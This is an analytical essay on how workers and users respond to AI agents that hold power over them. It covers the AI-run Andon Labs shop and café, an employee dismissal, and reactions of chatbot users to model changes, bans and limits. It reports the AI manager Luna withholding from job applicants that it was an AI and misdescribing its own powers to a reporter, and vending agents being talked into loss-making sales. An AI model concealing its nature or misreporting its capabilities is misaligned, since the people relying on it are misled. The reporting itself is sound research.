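According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop, gave Luna $100,000, a card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, hired the staff and managed the rota. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona handles everything at the café from hiring to ordering supplies, while baristas make the coffee.

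People at Andon Labs kept some of the most important powers. In NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, they describe opening a bank account for Luna and approving its larger purchases. Andon Labs also employs the shop's workers directly and guarantees their pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's promise, qualified with "For now", that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

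This protection makes the shop a weak test of how people behave when an AI controls outcomes they depend on. Employees who ignore Luna don't risk being unable to pay their rent, whereas Vladimir does when he refuses a trip. But Luna still influences the employees' hours and pay, and one of them lost their job because of its recommendation.

Unlike couriers dealing with a pricing algorithm, employees can ask Luna what it is allowed to do, but the answer may be wrong. Luna told NBC News that its work included signing the lease and that it had ordered tea, but a human had signed the lease and the shop doesn't sell tea. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, said that Luna could "technically" fire staff. Four months later Luna recommended a dismissal, but people made the final decision. A worker who planned around Luna's description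 of its own powers could therefore make mistakes.

### Being hired and watched by an AI

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment website Indeed and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. It didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that disclosure would "likely deter good applicants". Several applicants were wary anyway, and one couldn't understand why the interviewer wouldn't show its face.

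Felix Johnson told NBC News he had first worried that the job advert was a scam. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised." He took the job, so his reaction can't represent people put off by an AI interviewer. According to SUCCESS, a business magazine, 42 per cent of workers told the firm Businessolver that they would accept an AI boss, and Luna's staff presumably come from that group.

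Luna can examine still images from a security camera in the shop. When it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules on phones in the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian". Johnson knew that an AI was watching him, but said it was "not that bad, at least not yet". The students in Schlund and Zitek's experiments objected more to an AI monitor, but it had just criticised their work. Johnson was also speaking to a reporter as his employer launched the shop, which may have discouraged him from complaining.

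The stricter rule isn't evidence that anyone put their phone away. Luna later lost the whole handbook from its memory, so it may not have been able to enforce the rule for long.

The clearest sign of fear came from the painter Luna hired for the shop's mural, who was not an employee. The painter didn't know at first that the client was an AI, and called the experience "a bit demoralizing and depressing". The painter asked NBC News for anonymity, fearing that Luna might retaliate against someone with anti-AI views. Luna had little power over the painter, who had finished the job and had other clients. The fear seems to have come from a belief about what an AI might be able to do. People who know Luna only by reputation may hold such beliefs more easily than those who see it make mistakes every day.

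### Living with the agent's mistakes

The baristas in Stockholm question Mona's decisions openly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

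Employees at a coffee shop run by the AI chatbot Mona began to display Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak calls the shelf a "wall of shame" and complains that he can't use what is on it for anything on the menu. He also says "Ordering isn't really her strong suit," which shows he has at least learned where Mona is likely to go wrong.

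These baristas advertise their manager's failings, whereas the students in Stevens's experiments made excuses for a person who would judge them. Few people would openly mock a human boss who controlled their shifts. But the baristas' real employer is a research company that studies what AI agents get wrong, and the company has itself publicised the shelf. Mocking Mona may therefore carry no risk for them and may even please the company.

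Correcting an order after the eggs arrive doesn't show that staff planned for the mistake, and the shelf is evidence only that they noticed errors afterwards. A barista who expected errors might check every order before it went out or keep a private list of what the café needed. Some of the agents' errors would be hard to plan for. The day after the San Francisco shop opened, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Leah Stamm, who works for Andon Labs, learned that Luna had booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and needed her there.

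Employees may also be unable to do parts of their job when the agent is offline. Two visitors tried to buy mugs from the San Francisco shop in June, while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or a payment app, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. This is task dependence, since the employee needed Luna to make a sale. It doesn't show that the employee was afraid of Luna, because they couldn't have taken a payment without access to the till.

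### A lenient boss

Both agents have been lenient about leave and lateness. They approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to an earlier Andon Labs report cited by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna answered "no worries" when people were late, gave them days off even when the shop had to close, and offered to lend an employee money. Employees and the lab described the AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb."

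Leniency isn't always good for workers. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. If an agent readily agrees to extra shifts, a tired employee may be the one who has to know the legal limit.

### The dismissal

Luna wrote a handbook with a clear policy on lateness six days before it hired staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

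One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and the shop opened 68 minutes late. The Next Web says Luna spent months giving increasingly strong warnings and arranging extra training, but took no contractual action. Luna sounds less strict in TechFeed's account, which says Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The handbook was no longer in Luna's memory.

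The employee disobeyed Luna in other ways too. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to a shop, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the store. People in a laboratory may follow an arbitrary rule from ChatGPT about as often as one from a stranger, but this worker had seen for months that very little happened to people who broke Luna's rules.

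Andon Labs eventually intervened, telling Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the handbook and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit." Luna found the policy but recommended only a warning. Someone at the lab pointed out that the employee had already received formal warnings. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning followed by a two-week improvement plan.

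People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the employee. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna advised that a human should tell the employee in a conversation, and a human carried out the dismissal.

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, but acknowledged that Luna had needed a reminder. In that reminder, the lab asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", which suggests an answer, and it prompted Luna again when Luna proposed something milder. The case is better evidence that an agent will recommend dismissal when its overseers push for it than that it will decide to dismiss someone unprompted.

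Barmann suggests that the employee was seeing what they could get away with. If so, the employee predicted Luna well. Each late arrival without a penalty gave them reason to expect none the next time, and they were wrong only when the humans behind Luna stepped in. But the employee could also have been late for reasons unrelated to Luna, such as a long journey or a second job. The published details come from Andon Labs, which was running the trial, employed the worker and prompted the dismissal. It would be evidence of exploitation if records showed that the same person arrived on time for a human boss, or arrived later and later as Luna's warnings had no consequences.

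### After the dismissal

The dismissal didn't unsettle one employee who had worked at the shop part-time since it opened, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange. He told Pirate Wires, which visited that weekend, that he was more worried about Luna not making money. He called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees found working for an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but doesn't identify them. The part-time employee's account is more useful because he described his own job to a reporter in the shop, though he is only one person.

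He may also have been judging Luna shortly before its underlying model changed. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. The Star gives Luna's model at the time of the dismissal as Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web gives Sonnet 4.6. By December, a screen in the shop identified Luna as Claude Fable 5.2, as shown in a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

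Changing the model behind an AI manager can change how strict it is. Andon Labs replayed the lateness case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o chose it in 20 per cent of runs. Three runs per model are too few to measure strictness precisely, but the differences are large enough to matter to an employee. Someone who has spent months learning how much Luna tolerates could find that knowledge out of date after an upgrade, even though the manager's name has not changed.

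The models were much more lenient with applicants. Luna recommended replacing the dismissed worker with someone who had missed their first interview, and the models made the same recommendation in all 21 replays. When the lab reminded them what had gone wrong with the last employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna couldn't reach any referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The lab insisted on at least one reference and turned the candidate down. Unless a human checks, an applicant might therefore have more success with Luna by talking well than by having a good work history.

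### Talking an agent into a bad deal

Andon Labs had already seen people take advantage of an AI agent. In Project Vend, its partnership with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated another AI vending machine into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

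Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its vending agents, like Claudius, regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, so customers had no need to ingratiate themselves. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence that nobody could outwit, but people have more reason to bargain than to pander when an agent will sell at a loss if asked nicely.

Luna can also be persuaded, though not by everyone. Its first customer, Petr Lebedev, asked for a discount, saying he might make a YouTube video about the shop, and was given a sweatshirt worth about $70. When NBC News asked for a discount on a candle, Luna refused. Lebedev's offer of possible publicity may have made the difference, but two cases are too few to tell.

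Better models and tools have made some tricks harder. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic upgraded Claudius and gave it tools for tracking customers and stock. Claudius's loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to make Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, misbehave. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a letter forged on hotel notepaper to make a request seem official.

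These people were customers or testers, and most were trying a new system that they were free to break. Someone who haggled with Claudius risked, at worst, paying full price. An employee who takes advantage of an AI manager has more to lose, even when the manager is as forgiving as Luna, because a less forgiving human can still read the agent's records.

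## Chatbot users: courtesy, caution and loss of access

Many people rely on a chatbot for work, advice or company. About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Users depend on the model for good answers and on the company behind it for access. The company can change the model, limit how much people use it or close their accounts. If depending on a chatbot makes people ingratiating, as depending on a human superior can, the way they talk to the chatbot should show some sign of it.

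### Why people say "please"

In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK, about half of whom used AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67 per cent of the American users and 71 per cent of the British users said they were polite to AI. More than four in five of the polite users said it was the nice or right thing to do. The others, 18 per cent in the US and 17 per cent in the UK, said they were polite in case of an AI uprising.

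This minority is 18 per cent of the polite American users but 12 per cent of all American users, which is the figure some reports give. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* instead attributes the 18 per cent to an earlier poll and says it has since fallen to 12. That looks like a mix-up, because its figures imply no change in the total share of polite users, whereas TechRadar reports a rise. About 60 people chose the uprising, or 6 per cent of everyone surveyed.

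Their answer is weak evidence of fear, since someone might pick it because it is the funniest option. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes the uprising as a "running gag" that began when ChatGPT came out, and Tom's Guide calls the survey answer tongue-in-cheek. A joke can also hide some real unease, but to measure that unease, a pollster would have to ask people how worried they are and whether they would be ruder if they weren't worried.

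In a June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans by Talker Research, 39 per cent thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow. But when polite users were asked for their reasons, 68 per cent said "it's just my way" and 29 per cent said that everyone deserves manners, human or not. Apparently, people can expect their behaviour to be taken into account without that being their main reason for saying "please". The respondents had opted in to online surveys, so they may not be typical.

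A larger and newer YouGov poll covers behaviour but not motives. In mid-2025 it surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43 per cent said they regularly used "please" or "thank you" with AI, while 17 per cent said they never did (KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*). In related research on Americans, YouGov found that people with management responsibilities were the most courteous group it profiled, which one would not expect if courtesy to AI came from feeling powerless.

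Some people are polite because they think it improves the answers. Scientific American describes a Japanese study in which polite prompts could produce better responses, though excessive flattery could make them worse. The models in that study are now old, but the belief persists. In 2026, Scripps News reported that most office workers say "please" and "thank you" to AI, and quoted an AI specialist who said these words "aren't superstitions". The poll, by Talker Research, over-represents senior staff, as 60 per cent of respondents said they were in upper leadership positions.

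A user who says "please" to get a better answer is trying to please the system, but only as someone does when choosing good search terms. They are not afraid of what the system might do to them.

Different motives for politeness should lead to different behaviour. Someone who cares only about getting good answers has no reason to end a chat with "thank you", because it can't improve an answer they already have. Someone hedging against a future AI would have less reason to be polite in a chat they knew would leave no record. Someone who is polite from habit would be polite in both cases. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that he writes "please" because it is good prompting practice, and "thank you" because of his Michigan upbringing.

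Evidence of rudeness also counts against fear as an explanation for courtesy to chatbots. In *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, Williams reports a survey by the software company Tidio in which most respondents had sworn at a chatbot at least once. The target may have been a shop's support bot, which had less to offer them than the assistant they use every day.

### When Replika changed

Replika is an app that provides an AI friend or partner, and roughly half its users have a romantic relationship with theirs. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject".

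*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and the number of posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Upset users had more reason to post, so these figures don't measure how common distress was among all Replika users.

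In March 2023 Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested such an offer on 320 users of AI companions, who imagined that an update had made theirs cold and uninterested. Their expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the offer and 39 with it. Other participants imagined an update that did not change the companion's behaviour. For them, the offer raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

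Similar reactions have followed changes to other services. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues used Reddit posts to study 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change took away more of what had sustained the relationship. The average increase probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update because, unless users had lost access completely, the researchers included a change only if there was already evidence that it had upset people.

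### Protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of these posts, from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described relying on it for things like work. One person called it "my partner in my creative business".

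Many users objected to losing the ability to choose a model, as well as to losing the model itself. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 per cent against 15), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The complaint about choice resembles Pettit's objection to unchecked power, since it would apply even if GPT-5 had been better.

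OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used an AI model to classify 57,419 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users made demands in 27,560 of the posts. In 46 per cent of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o. Only 2.3 per cent of all the posts were mainly about alternatives.

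These users directed their efforts at the company, which had already given in once. But a hashtag about keeping a model attracts people who want to keep it, and neither study includes anyone who switched to a rival without complaining.

### Preparing for the next loss

People in companion communities make plans to leave. Forum members in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) advise one another to keep logs or PDFs of important conversations. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues studied nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. They found people writing instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour through updates, or moving the companion to another company's service. Participants considered the companies' changes more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public.

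Whether someone can move to another platform seems to depend on what they think the companion is. A user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) described the same companion on a new platform, saying, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Users who talked this way tended to blame the platform for any damage and to see the companion as its victim. By contrast, a #Keep4o protester wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks few of the protesters talked about moving because they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model.

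In Emerson's terms, a backup makes the user less dependent by giving them an alternative, but only if the copy is good enough. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user who copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another user said a companion recreated on a different service "would not feel like the same companion I had known".

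### Refusals, bans and usage limits

Studies of refusals mostly record how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users preferred a chatbot that fully complied, whether their reasons for asking were harmless or malicious. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) examined app reviews and found that 23 per cent of users who wrote about content policy complained that censorship kept them from creating mature or violent stories. There is some evidence that people then try to get around restrictions. Some of the more cheerful posts after Replika's change were about ways to bypass the filter, and Lee and colleagues cite research in which companion users strategically reworded their requests.

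Bans are harder to study because people who lose their accounts also drop out of the company's data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI but deliberately left out generic complaints about account access, so its data can't show how often people lose an account or how they respond.

Usage limits give the clearest examples of planning. Anthropic advises customers on some Claude plans to schedule intensive work around five-hour usage windows, but its changes to the limits have also changed the best schedule. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the company doubled the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours for two weeks that month. It then made peak-hour sessions use up the allowance faster, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they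 would previously have avoided. Inventive HQ says that Anthropic dropped the peak-hours rule for its Pro and Max plans in May. A subscriber who moved work to the evening in April would then have had little reason to keep it there.

Individual users have adapted in several ways:

- For *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers spread one evaluation over a couple of days while they waited for their Claude quotas to refresh.
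- The mathematical project in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) outgrew a $20 monthly subscription. The researcher took out a $200 one and still reached its limits every week.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists a post by someone who built a tool to resume work automatically when Claude's limit reset.
- The blogger thinkingaides, in *Claude’s (Weekly) Limits*, had two other assistants to use during a lockout, and asked one of them to explain when Claude's "week" began.

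The blogger had no deadlines that depended on Claude and treated the lockout as a puzzle, but thought people who needed Claude for work would already be looking for alternatives. There is no good estimate of how many users respond in the ways these cases show.

Being polite does not help users avoid usage limits, and sending a separate "thank you" uses a little computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the electricity cost of users' politeness at "tens of millions of dollars".

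### When the chatbot can end the conversation

Users would have more reason to placate a chatbot that could end the conversation itself. Microsoft's Bing Chat could do this, and *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) quotes instructions for it to do so in a confrontation with the user. Anthropic has since given Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations. Bing's users complained that it ended conversations too often, but it is unclear from these complaints whether the same people also became more polite.

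A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) triggered a red warning, feared a ban and typed a dramatic "farewell, thank you for everything" to the chatbot. Nothing happened, and the user recalled that "we laughed together at the false alarm". The message was affectionate but didn't ask the chatbot for mercy.

Users of companion chatbots come closest to trying to please a model. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which people who depended on Replika felt they had to attend to its needs and emotions. Some people in Lee and colleagues' study felt compelled to treat their companions with respect. But people also attend to the needs of friends and pets that have no power over them. This behaviour would be ingratiation only if users were trying to get something they thought the companion controlled, such as its affection.

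Replika's 2023 change came close to testing this, because the companions suddenly seemed to reject their users. Some users posted messages of affection and loyalty, but more visibly, users blamed Luka, demanded refunds and looked for ways around the filter. So far, we have much better evidence that users adapt to a company's control over access than that they flatter a model because they depend on it. However, most of this evidence comes from public posts, where people address the company or one another. Any flattery would be in private chats, so researchers would need to compare chats from before and after a threat to access.
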